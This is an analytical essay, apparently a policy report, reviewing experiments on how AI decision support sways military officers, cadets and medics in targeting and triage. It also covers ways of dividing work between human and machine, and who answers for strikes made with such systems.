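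Changing an answer was reasonable, given what the participants believed. Suppose someone is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, only one can be right, and the chance that it is the robot is (0.8 × 0.28) / (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72), or 61 per cent, so switching is the better bet. But the robot's random answers were right only half the time, which lowers the chance to 28 per cent. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.9.

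Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, lists anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to machines, among the ways decision support could undermine moral agency. Holbrook and colleagues found that a humanlike appearance made little difference to a robot's influence. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its projected image. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of the contested identifications when the robot had a face and gestures, and 65.1 per cent when it was a box with cameras that displayed its verdicts as text. A plain military display could therefore be almost as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

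Participants were less likely to abandon a correct identification than an incorrect one, and less likely to switch from "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of about 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. The second experiment had similar results.

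Confidence may also explain why some experiments find no effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, describes experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot, with or without AI that analysed what they were seeing. In fairly simple situations, where participants trusted what they saw, the AI made their choices neither better nor worse. A commander at a headquarters who has to judge what is behind a wall has much less reason to be confident.

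### Experience with AI and military training

Horowitz and Kahn studied who is most likely to follow a machine. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing.

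People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they may have given way in as many as 46 per cent of the disagreements. They followed well-tested advisers more often than untested ones. Horowitz and Kahn also combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those further up and 16 per cent at the top. On this account, people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they find out more.

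The top end of that curve is based on few people, since about three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.31 on an index that runs to 1. Switching also measures influence, not error. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds without time pressure, which is little better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To see who followed bad advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong,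 the estimates are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, whether it was a human or an AI, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this but do not claim to have proved it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who had taken the survey three years earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

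The same study reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. The figure for cadets is probably misleading as evidence of algorithm aversion, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as rejecting its advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis contains 516. The lower rate of following bad advice is a more reliable result.

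### The first number on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Suppose that, from the drone video alone, an officer would expect the night strike to kill 10 residents, but the screen already shows an old estimate of 4. The officer thinks 4 is too low and raises the estimate to 7, halfway to 10. This is below the casualty threshold of 8, so the strike does not go to a higher headquarters. The officer questioned the machine's output, and the record would show a correction.

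It is uncertain whether officers are prone to this with civilian deaths. The officers in the experiment by Statman and colleagues showed no such effect, but their task was to state how many deaths they would accept, not to estimate how many people were in a building.

The experiments on aircraft and drone targets measured how often people change their minds, because participants gave their own answer before they received the machine's. In a command post, an officer may well see the software's figure before forming a separate view, and so have no earlier answer to change. The experiments therefore don't establish how much advice influences decisions in practice, and they could understate it.

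### Time pressure and shared responsibility

Checking a recommendation takes time, so people in a hurry are likely to check less. Some civilian research supports this. In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, people accepted or rejected automated advice on which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they caught fewer of the system's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

Military experiments have not found such a clear effect. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators, with either 4 or 15 seconds per decision. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of rounds where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent where it was clearly wrong, and 60 per cent where they had to weigh enemy fighters against a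 high risk to civilians or infrastructure. The paper reports no effect of the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked.

*Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment with cadets and officers in which the AI's suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make a wrong and morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not make this worse. The direction of the advice also matters. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino's team had cadets make such choices alone, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

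A four-second limit is a poor model of the rocket case, where the commander has hours. Staffs are more likely to run short of time because they have too many targets to check than because they must make any one decision in seconds.

Advice can also make a decision feel less like one's own. An analyst may approve a doubtful target because the commander will review it, and the commander may then approve it because the software and the analyst already have. In the Belgian experiment, participants rated their responsibility after each decision on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was also slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds to decide (71) than when they had 15 (73).

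These drops are real but small, and people who score 69 on such a scale still feel largely responsible. The study did not test whether feeling less responsible led anyone to attack more readily. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants appeared to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave them a wrong recommendation.

### Sixty-two cadets and two opposite recommendations

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) is the most direct test of whether a machine can change how military people weigh lives. This field study followed 62 US military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, as part of a military strategy course, they worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot assistant with a humanlike face and 21 to a human assistant.

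After a final simulation, each cadet faced an invented war in which millions would die and chose one of five outcomes.

| Option | Approximate total deaths | Who recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice all soldiers, save all civilians | 6 million | The adviser, the second time |
| Sacrifice most soldiers, save most civilians | 6 million | |
| Balance the deaths of soldiers and civilians | 5 million | |
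| Sacrifice most civilians, save most soldiers | 5 million | |
| Sacrifice all civilians, save all soldiers | 4 million | The adviser, the first time |

The cadets first chose without advice, and 61 per cent picked one of the three middle options. The adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and they chose a third time. Neither message contained new facts about the war, so the effect was like changing the weight on civilian safety in the decision matrix without changing any of the scores.

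After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and 28 of those 30 changed again after the second. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice and 14 ended with a different one. Another six cadets changed their choice only after the second recommendation. Every change after the second recommendation was towards fewer civilian deaths. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less so.

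The robot and the human had similar effects. The first recommendation moved 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 per cent). Among the cadets moved by the first recommendation, the second moved 18 of the 20 in the robot group and all 10 in the human group.

The cadets' comments suggest much more resistance to the robot than their choices do. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another called it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with a human adviser never questioned whether he could reason morally, though one called him an idiot and another could not remember who he was. Few cadets in either group said they were just following the adviser. Some followed the advice only partly, including one who took the "next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

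The cadets' reasons changed along with their choices. After the first recommendation, 49 per cent justified their answer by the number of lives saved or the success of the mission, and 33 per cent by a duty to protect civilians. After the second, the figures were 22 and 57 per cent. A commander's written reasons for a strike are still worth having, but the system's recommendation may have influenced them a good deal, even if they are sincere and well argued.

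It is unclear how much of this movement the advice caused, because no group of cadets answered three times without advice. Being asked the same question again can make people think their first answer was wrong. If 15 per cent of people would change for that reason alone, about nine of the 30 first changes had nothing to do with the adviser. But random second thoughts would have gone in both directions, and nearly all the changes were towards the advice, so it probably had some effect.

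A separate problem is that every cadet received the advice about total deaths first and the advice about civilians second. The second message may have changed the cadets' minds, or they may have taken it as permission to return to what they already believed. It may also have had the most influence simply because it came last. The researchers could have separated these explanations by reversing the order for half the cadets.

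The two messages may not have been equally persuasive either. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff tested advice on nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. AI and human advisers were about equally influential, as in the cadet study. Advice to follow a moral rule reliably moved people towards the rule, while advice to save the greatest number had little effect. This makes it more likely that the content of the second message contributed to the cadets' return to protecting civilians, but it is harder to reconcile with the 30 who moved after the first message. Those 30 may have moved partly because the cadets could shift by one step instead of making an all-or-nothing choice.

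The sample is also too small to show that robots and humans are equally persuasive. With groups of 41 and 21, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's. The study cannot show that three months of working together mattered, because no cadets received the same advice from an adviser they had just met.

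### From experiments to command in war

These experiments are good at showing cause and effect. Holbrook and colleagues made the robot disagree at random, so the reversals that followed cannot be due to the robot having detected something real. Across the studies, people who were unsure of their own answer were also easier to sway. This probably applies to commanders too, since rank and experience do not let them see who is inside a building.

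Armies should not expect their officers to reverse 58 or 67 per cent of their judgments when a program disagrees, because most participants were students, young cadets or members of the public, working alone on tasks they had just learned. A commander has years of experience and a staff that includes a lawyer and an intelligence officer. The staff can catch a mistake, but it can also make one harder to challenge, particularly when a senior officer has already endorsed the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues want similar tests with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers in mid or late career.

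Laboratory advice is also wrong far more often than advice from a useful military system would be, so real users could be more careless than the participants were. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. After 200 sound recommendations, an officer has little reason to study the next one closely. An experiment with ten or twelve rounds, half of them with bad advice, can't build up that kind of trust.

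Officers in a simulation know that nobody will die, and it is hard to predict how the knowledge that somebody will die would change their use of a machine's advice. They might check the advice more carefully, or be more willing to rely on it to ease the burden of the decision. Armed forces could learn more from their own records than from another survey of cadets, if those records showed how often officers rejected a recommendation, how long they spent considering it and, where the facts later became known, whether they were right.

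### What human review leaves behind

Even without knowing how often officers catch a system's errors, we can calculate how much the catch rate matters. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them, or 2 per cent, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 4 through, while reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 14 through. In both cases a human has approved every target that passed review, and an official could truthfully describe the system as 98 per cent accurate with full human review.

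Careful reviewers will also reject some correct targets. If they reject 5 per cent of the 980 sound proposals, they will make 49 mistaken rejections in addition to the 16 correct ones, so about three-quarters of their 65 rejections will be mistaken. A commander who sees only the missed opportunities may press them to object less often. If their catch rate then falls from 80 to 30 per cent, ten more wrong targets will get through.

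A better system can produce a worse result for the same reason. If the developers halve the error rate to 1 per cent, 1,000 targets will include only ten errors. But if reviewers relax because the system is rarely wrong, and catch only half of those errors, five will get through, compared with four before the improvement. Speed can also cancel an improvement. If staff use the better system to process 5,000 targets and still catch 80 per cent of the errors, they will approve ten wrong targets.

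Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person checks the advice independently. If two reviewers each catch 30 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, about 10 of 20 errors remain. If the second approves whatever the first approved, 14 remain. If both rely on the same outdated database entry, neither will catch an error in it, however careful they are.

Review also takes staff time. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 seconds each, the time one Israeli officer described spending on people marked by Lavender, takes about five and a half hours. At 30 minutes each, it takes 500 hours. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. If so, automation bias is the wrong diagnosis. An officer who approves a target under a rule that tolerates one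 error in ten is following the commander's policy, and training that officer to be more sceptical of the software would not change the rule.

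## Ways to divide the work between human and machine

In the calculations about 1,000 targets, a program makes proposals and people approve or reject them. The work can be divided in other ways, and the division determines what the commander sees first, which tasks never reach the commander and what happens when the commander and the program disagree. The table applies four designs to the rocket case.

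| Design | Order of work | In the rocket case | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The program recommends, then the commander approves or rejects | A ranked list puts the night strike at the top | The commander has to justify a rejection |
| Information only | The program supplies facts and ranges, then the commander compares the options | 10 expected deaths tonight (range 5 to 15), 3 at midday, no ranking | The dispute is about facts, which the staff can check |
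| Human first | The commander chooses, then the program lists objections | The commander picks the raid, and the program reports a lookout on the roof | The commander answers the objection or changes the plan |
| Handover | The program does routine tasks and passes moral choices to the commander | The program schedules drones and aircraft, and the commander decides between strike and raid | The commander can take a task back |

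Approval is the quickest way to divide the work, because the commander can accept a finished plan with one click, but a commander who rejects the plan may have no other ready. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on a tool meant to offer this kind of speed, and on continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

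The information-only design leaves the comparison to the commander but saves less time. Whoever picks the facts also influences the decision. If the screen shows expected deaths in the apartment block but leaves out the hospital's power cable, the night strike looks better even though the system hasn't recommended it.

If the commander decides before seeing the machine's view, the army has a record of that decision and can later measure how much the machine changed it. Deciding first doesn't guarantee independence, since participants in the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues also answered first and still often gave way to a robot whose advice was worthless. The wording of the machine's objection probably matters too. Somebody can check a claim like "two more families moved into the block on Tuesday", whereas "the night strike is better" invites the commander to give way.

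The handover design saves the commander's attention for the hardest choices, provided that something or someone can tell which choices those are.

### Seven health professionals and a shortage of beds

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch experiment that compared several ways to divide the work between human and machine in medical triage, where people must also choose who gets help. Seven health professionals had to send patients in a simulated pandemic to intensive care, a hospital ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited.

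Each professional first triaged 16 patients alone. In the next round, a program advised on each patient and showed the chances of survival under each kind of care. Then the program divided the patients between itself and the professional, who could overrule the division. In the last round, the program made every decision, following values the professional had entered in a questionnaire, and the professional could only watch.

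The professionals felt most in control when the program only advised. This was also the most popular design, though the paper's counts of who preferred it range from three of the seven to all seven. On a five-point scale, their sense of responsibility for the patients averaged about 4.6 with advice and 4.2 when they shared the patients with the program. When the program decided alone, they felt uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for its decisions. None felt that filling in the questionnaire had given them control, though some noticed that the program followed their answers.

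Dividing the patients between the professionals and the program caused a different problem. Five professionals found it hard to keep an overview, because the program could fill the last intensive care bed while they were still considering another patient. Similarly, in the rocket case, a scheduling program could make the routine decision to send the only available helicopter on a supply run, and the commander could then no longer order the raid.

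The program could explain its advice by showing its confidence level, the facts that had counted most, or the reasons for recommending one kind of care over another. The professionals rarely read these explanations during the task, mainly because they lacked time. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. Afterwards they all called explanations useful. They most often asked for one when they disagreed with the program, and five missed having the survival figures when a later round left them out.

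Many also treated disagreement as a sign that they should change their own decision. They thought the advice represented what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". It actually came from the pooled answers of ten non-experts, who had judged the patients without any limit on beds. A note on the screen saying where the advice came from might have helped more than an explanation of how the program reached it.

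Seven people are too few to rank the designs, and all seven used the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. A follow-up by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) had 21 participants without medical training and varied the order. An experienced ambulance nurse had judged in advance which decisions would comply with the triage guidelines. Compliance was highest when the human and the program divided the patients between them, followed by when the program advised the human. When the program decided alone, compliance was not reliably better than when the human worked alone.

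However, participants' ratings of their own control did not differ reliably between the designs, even when the program made every decision. Asking officers whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test of whether they are. The compliance score also has a weakness, because the nurse judged patients one at a time without knowing how many beds were free. Participants who broke a guideline to save a bed for someone sicker would have scored lower.

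### A drone designed from four ethical perspectives

Most of this work comes from TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, which has also applied it to military tasks. *Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented United Nations peace mission in which two soldiers watch an area with a drone that plans its own route. A tablet combines the drone's pictures with information from databases, one soldier assesses the scene and proposes a decision, and the team leader decides. The drone is unarmed, but if the soldier labels someone "enemy troops, threat", others may shoot that person.

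Steen and colleagues work through the design from four perspectives:

- A utilitarian version lists the possible actions and adds up the benefits and harms of each.
- A deontological version, based on duties, concentrates on protecting people's ability to reason and decide for themselves.
- Relational ethics draws attention to the mission's relationship with local people, whom a low-flying drone may frighten even if it is unarmed.
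- Virtue ethics asks how soldiers develop good judgment over time.

Steen and colleagues recommend using the four in parallel, though they present their sketches as thought experiments, not as a tested product. For the rocket case, a utilitarian display would compare expected deaths, while a relational one would address how the strike would affect the army's standing in the district. Seeing both would make the commander less likely to treat a single total as the whole decision. It would also give the commander more to read, and the health professionals skipped much of what they had.

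They also warn that soldiers have very little meaningful control if an interface leads them always to follow its output or always to ignore it. An army could look for either pattern in its records without knowing whether any particular decision was right.

### Recognising a moral choice

Before a machine can hand a moral decision to a human, one of them has to recognise it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) describes a "mixed control" pattern in which the machine does the non-moral work and the human takes over on noticing a moral decision. The human therefore has to watch the routine work, which uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. Van Diggelen also describes an alternative, called a light form of moral agency, in which the machine recognises that a decision is morally sensitive and leaves it to a person.

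Van der Waa and colleagues argue that a machine needs a less sophisticated model of human values to recognise a moral choice than to resolve one. That seems right for obvious cases. A program can detect that two patients need the last bed without being able to work out who should get it, just as it can detect that a strike has an expected death toll above zero.

Their own program shows how much such a trigger can miss. Symptoms gave each patient 1 to 3 points, and the professional's views on age, profession, gender and children could each add or subtract 0.25. Patients with at least 2.5 points went to intensive care, and the program left the decision to a human when patients tied for the last bed. A moderately ill patient with 2 points could gain 0.5 for having children and a medical job and go to intensive care without a human decision, even though family and job had decided the case.

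Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, built a more elaborate trigger for simulated firefighting. They asked 54 people to rate the moral sensitivity of various situations and fitted formulas to the answers. For the choice between searching for victims and fighting the fire, the formula was

sensitivity = 0.37 + *V* + 0.002*R* + *L*

where *V* is 0 if nobody is inside, 3.74 if this is unknown, 4.63 for one victim and 4.65 for several. *R* is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, and *L* is 0.39 if nobody knows where the fire started and 0 otherwise. With 100 minutes left and an unknown source, an empty building scores 0.96, a building that may or may not contain people scores 4.70, and one with a single known victim scores 5.59.

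Verhagen and colleagues tested two versions of the robot with 72 participants. One handed decisions that scored above 3.5 to a human, and the other only those above 5.0. Both would have handed over the decision about the building with a known victim, but only the first would have done so for the building where nobody knew whether there was a victim. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes a moral decision before the fire starts. In practice, the version with the lower threshold left 71 per cent of the decisions to people and the other left 19 per cent, yet only 53 per cent of participants noticed a difference.

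A trigger like this also depends on accurate data. A program that took the Minab school's database entry to mean "no civilians inside" would have given the strike a low score and treated it as routine. Because of the faulty record, the commander would have lost the chance to ask about children.

A partial remedy is for the program to hand a decision to the commander when information is missing or old, as well as when it predicts harm. In the rocket case, an outdated resident count would trigger a handover even if that count was zero. The commander would receive many more cases, most of them harmless, and if overloaded might start approving them without reading them. The rule would still miss records that are recent but wrong.

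### Matching a machine to a person's values

Another approach, tried by the US defence research agency DARPA, is to give the machine the values of a person whom others trust. Its In the Moment programme, which DARPA (2022) announced for "difficult domains where there is no agreed upon right answer", began with battlefield triage. Developers normally test a program against correct answers, but in these domains experts disagree about what those are. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the alternative as matching algorithms to the "key decision-making attributes" of trusted humans. According to DARPA's *When should machines decide*, the programme goes beyond advice and supports algorithms that people trust to make such decisions independently.

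Researchers first give a person a series of dilemmas and estimate from the answers how strongly each attribute influences that person. McVay, de Visser and colleagues use four attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. "Merit focus" is the tendency to prioritise patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is the tendency to favour one's own unit. The other two concern the medic's own safety and whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current ones.

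In the version built by the software company Kitware, a language model then scores each option against these attributes, and a separate statistical model turns the scores into a recommendation. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) presents this separation as a way to make the reasoning easier to follow.

McVay and colleagues tested whether matching matters by showing 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, the decisions of matched, unmatched and deliberately mismatched systems. Participants trusted a system more when its choices resembled their own. The effect was reliable but small, with a correlation of about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When participants who delegated had to choose between a matched system and an unmatched one, they picked the matched one 85 per cent of the time. Because this choice was between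 two machines, it does not show how many medics would rather have decided for themselves.

The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, extends the method to cybersecurity. Kitware reports that DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent in the first phase. The result from the medics was also 85 per cent, but the two figures measure different things.

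British forces tried the same methods in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes the trials but gives no results. Participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic, learning only afterwards that it was an AI. This design helps separate the effect of shared values from people's attitudes to machines, but it can't show whether medics would knowingly delegate to an AI.

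The main objection is that matching someone's values does not make those values right. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software that adjusts language models in this way, gives an example with an injured thief and an injured person who had tried to stop him. The unadjusted model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. Set to a high concern for "moral desert", it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit". This is what the adjustment is meant to do, but it makes the more seriously injured patient wait. Affiliation focus also raises a legal problem. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so a system that copied a medic's preference for comrades could break that rule repeatedly.

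DARPA's approach has a reasonable defence. Some values will enter the system anyway, as the equal weights in the decision matrix did, and an experienced medic's values are probably better than a developer's defaults. But even though experts disagree about hard cases, not every expert's answer is acceptable. A medic's trust in the system is a poor test of whether its answers are acceptable, because a biased medic would presumably trust a machine with the same bias.

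Shared values also do not correct a system's factual errors. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision to delegate should depend on a system's accuracy and available actions as well as its values. A system that gives harm to the residents the same weight as the commander does will still recommend the night strike if its records wrongly show that the block is empty.

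Matching the program's values to the commander's has another drawback in the human-first design, which is meant to bring out disagreement. The program would seldom object on moral grounds. It might be more useful to give it the values of a respected officer who puts more weight on residents' lives, and to tell the commander so.

### What the screen shows and what it asks for

One safeguard for any of these designs is to show competing values side by side, without adding them into a total. The closest test of this is the firefighting experiment. Some participants saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, others saw how much each fact had contributed to the sensitivity score, and the rest saw neither. Those who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robot, especially sensitive ones that the more autonomous robot had kept. The effect was modest, and Verhagen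 and colleagues found no reliable improvement in their overall measure of human control.

Adding a range and a date to an estimate addresses a different weakness, because it shows how uncertain and how old the estimate is. A commander who sees "10 deaths (5 to 15), residents last counted three weeks ago" instead of just "10 deaths" has a reason to send a drone for a newer count. The triage and firefighting experiments did not test either feature. Palantir has since added broadly similar checks to Maven.

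Reasons written after a recommendation may partly repeat it, as the cadet study suggests. A commander could instead write two sentences of reasons before opening the ranking and add to them afterwards. Johnson also proposes logging dissent, which would preserve the doubts of an analyst whom the commander overruled. The proposal is part of a framework that includes audit trails and measures of how often people override the system, and Johnson does not present it as a tested result.

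The evidence on adding delay is mixed. A few extra seconds helped people catch a system's errors in the civilian experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, but made no clear difference in the Belgian military one. Neither experiment tested anything like an hour's pause in a headquarters. Delay can also harm people if the cell is about to fire, so it makes most sense when tied to a particular check. A forty-minute wait could change the decision if it gives a drone time to reach the building, but probably not if staff spend it looking at the same screen.

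Finally, staff could use the machine to look for reasons not to strike. One program would nominate the building, and another would search for signs of children, recent changes of use or an analyst's forgotten note. The second program needs different sources, or it will repeat the first one's mistakes. It will also raise many false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 of them wrong, a program that objects to 60 per cent of the wrong targets and 10 per cent of the sound ones will raise 12 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones. Officers who learn that nine objections in ten are mistaken may stop reading them, so each objection should name a fact that someone can check quickly, such as a playground in last month's satellite image.

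Armies would have to test any of these measures with the people who will use them. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, which reports on an experiment with 462 participants, recommends measuring how people and AI perform together on a range of challenging cases. For a targeting system, those cases should include an occupied apartment block that the database lists as empty, because almost any design would look safe in a test made up only of correctly labelled rocket launchers.

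## Who answers for a decision made with a machine

Suppose the commander orders the night strike because the database lists the apartment block as nearly empty, and ten residents die. An analyst had approved the estimate, a separate office maintains the database and a company wrote the software. American officials say that responsibility lies with people. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official added that "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. In 2019, government experts discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva agreed on a similar principle, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial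 intelligence and international peace and security*).

These statements rule out blaming the software. They don't settle which human is responsible, because "the human operator and the chain of command" can include dozens of people. They also don't distinguish between two kinds of responsibility. The commander has to explain the strike, have it investigated and help prevent another one because it happened under his or her command, but that alone isn't enough to justify blame or punishment.

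### When blame is fair

A person can fairly be blamed for a decision if they knew enough about what was likely to happen, had some control over it, had time to think and had a real chance to refuse. Each of these conditions comes in degrees, and a decision support system can weaken or strengthen all of them.

Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have found out. Klaus warns in *Transcending weapon systems*, an essay on the ICRC's blog that gives the author's own view, that the opacity of machine learning can keep staff from finding a system's mistakes. Commanders can use a program without knowing how it works, as they do with radios, but they need to know how often it is wrong in conditions like the ones they face and how old its data is. If the army never measured the error rate, the people who put the system into service without testing it deserve much of the blame. A commander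 who knew it was untested and relied on it anyway deserves some too.

A commander needs more than the final say to control a decision. If the program discarded the raid before the commander saw the list, the commander could only approve or reject an air strike. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the reported Israeli systems and argue that such tools now help identify, select and nominate targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

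Adding staff can provide some of the time needed to review targets. Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East until 2025, has said that his headquarters built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Giving each target ten minutes of one officer's attention would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. An army can find 21 officers, but it would then be inaccurate to say that the commander decides. Klaus also expects the pace of a fast system to become the standard, so that staff come to resent anyone who slows things down to check.

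That resentment also affects the chance to refuse. Klaus fears that cautious officers could face peer pressure or even bullying, and also worries about soldiers receiving routes, targets and methods on a screen in armies that have traditionally set the aim and left the method to the subordinate. Johnson proposes mandatory override mechanisms. These would make refusal technically possible, but officers may still not use them if they expect to lose a promotion for it.

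The same software can make blame fairer by helping the commander make a more informed decision. It can show the date of the resident count, which a paper map might not, and it can find the relevant video in seconds, which leaves more time to watch it.

### Skills that fade

Deskilling is the loss of a professional skill through lack of practice. Klaus expects it among staffs that leave planning and threat assessment to software, and thinks that virtues such as courage and mercy also need regular practice. The essay gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

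In a hypothetical headquarters, the planning system fails one evening in fifty, perhaps because the enemy jams its data link. Officers who often estimate civilian harm by hand catch eight in ten of the errors in a hurried estimate, while officers who have not done so for two years catch four in ten. The loss of skill hardly shows on the other 49 evenings, so the headquarters may discover it only when the system fails. The officers on duty that night would make the mistakes, but much of the blame would belong to whoever stopped the exercises in which officers worked without the software.

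The argument depends on the system being reliable enough that people stop practising, but still failing sometimes. Losing the manual skill would do little practical harm if the system never failed, and nobody would lose the skill if it failed every night.

### Faults the operator could not see

An analyst approves an estimate of two residents. The phone data for the district was missing that day, and the program filled the gap with last month's figures without marking them. After the strike, investigators find a record that the analyst clicked "approve" at 22.14, but none of the meeting two years earlier at which developers decided not to mark filled gaps. The analyst is easy to identify and may take the blame for a fault the screen did not show.

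This argument holds only if the system hid the fault. If it showed a warning and the analyst dismissed it, the analyst deserves the blame. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of the Minab school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. People can be asked the same question well before the strike.

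| Fault behind the night strike | Who could most easily have prevented it | When the commander shares the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The resident count is three weeks old | The office that maintains the count | The date was on the screen |
| The program fills gaps without marking them | The developers | Testers had warned the headquarters |
| Equal weights put the strike first | The officer who accepted the defaults | The commander never asked about the weights |
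| Analysts get 20 seconds per estimate | Whoever set the pace | The commander set it or knew about it |

With this many people involved, each can say somebody else is responsible. After Minab, Palantir replied that the underlying data was not its responsibility, which may be correct under its contracts. But a company also decides what its software does with a ten-year-old record. Robin Geiss heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which is drafting voluntary guidelines for the industry. He said in October that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate in line with international law, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

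Sharing responsibility for a mistake does not necessarily reduce each person's blame. If two officers each ignore a warning that either could have acted on, they may each deserve as much blame as someone who ignored it alone. A commander therefore cannot reduce their own blame by showing that the database office was careless too. When several people are responsible, everyone may assume that someone else has checked, so nobody does. An army can reduce this risk by naming, before the operation, who is responsible for the date of the data, the weights and the alerts.

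### Staff, instruments and records

Commanders have long relied on scouts, weather forecasts, artillery tables and analysts they have never met, and they are still held responsible for their decisions. Corn similarly compares AI to humans, saying that both are only as good as the data they can draw on. On this view, software changes little, because commanders must answer for whether they relied on it sensibly, as with any other source.

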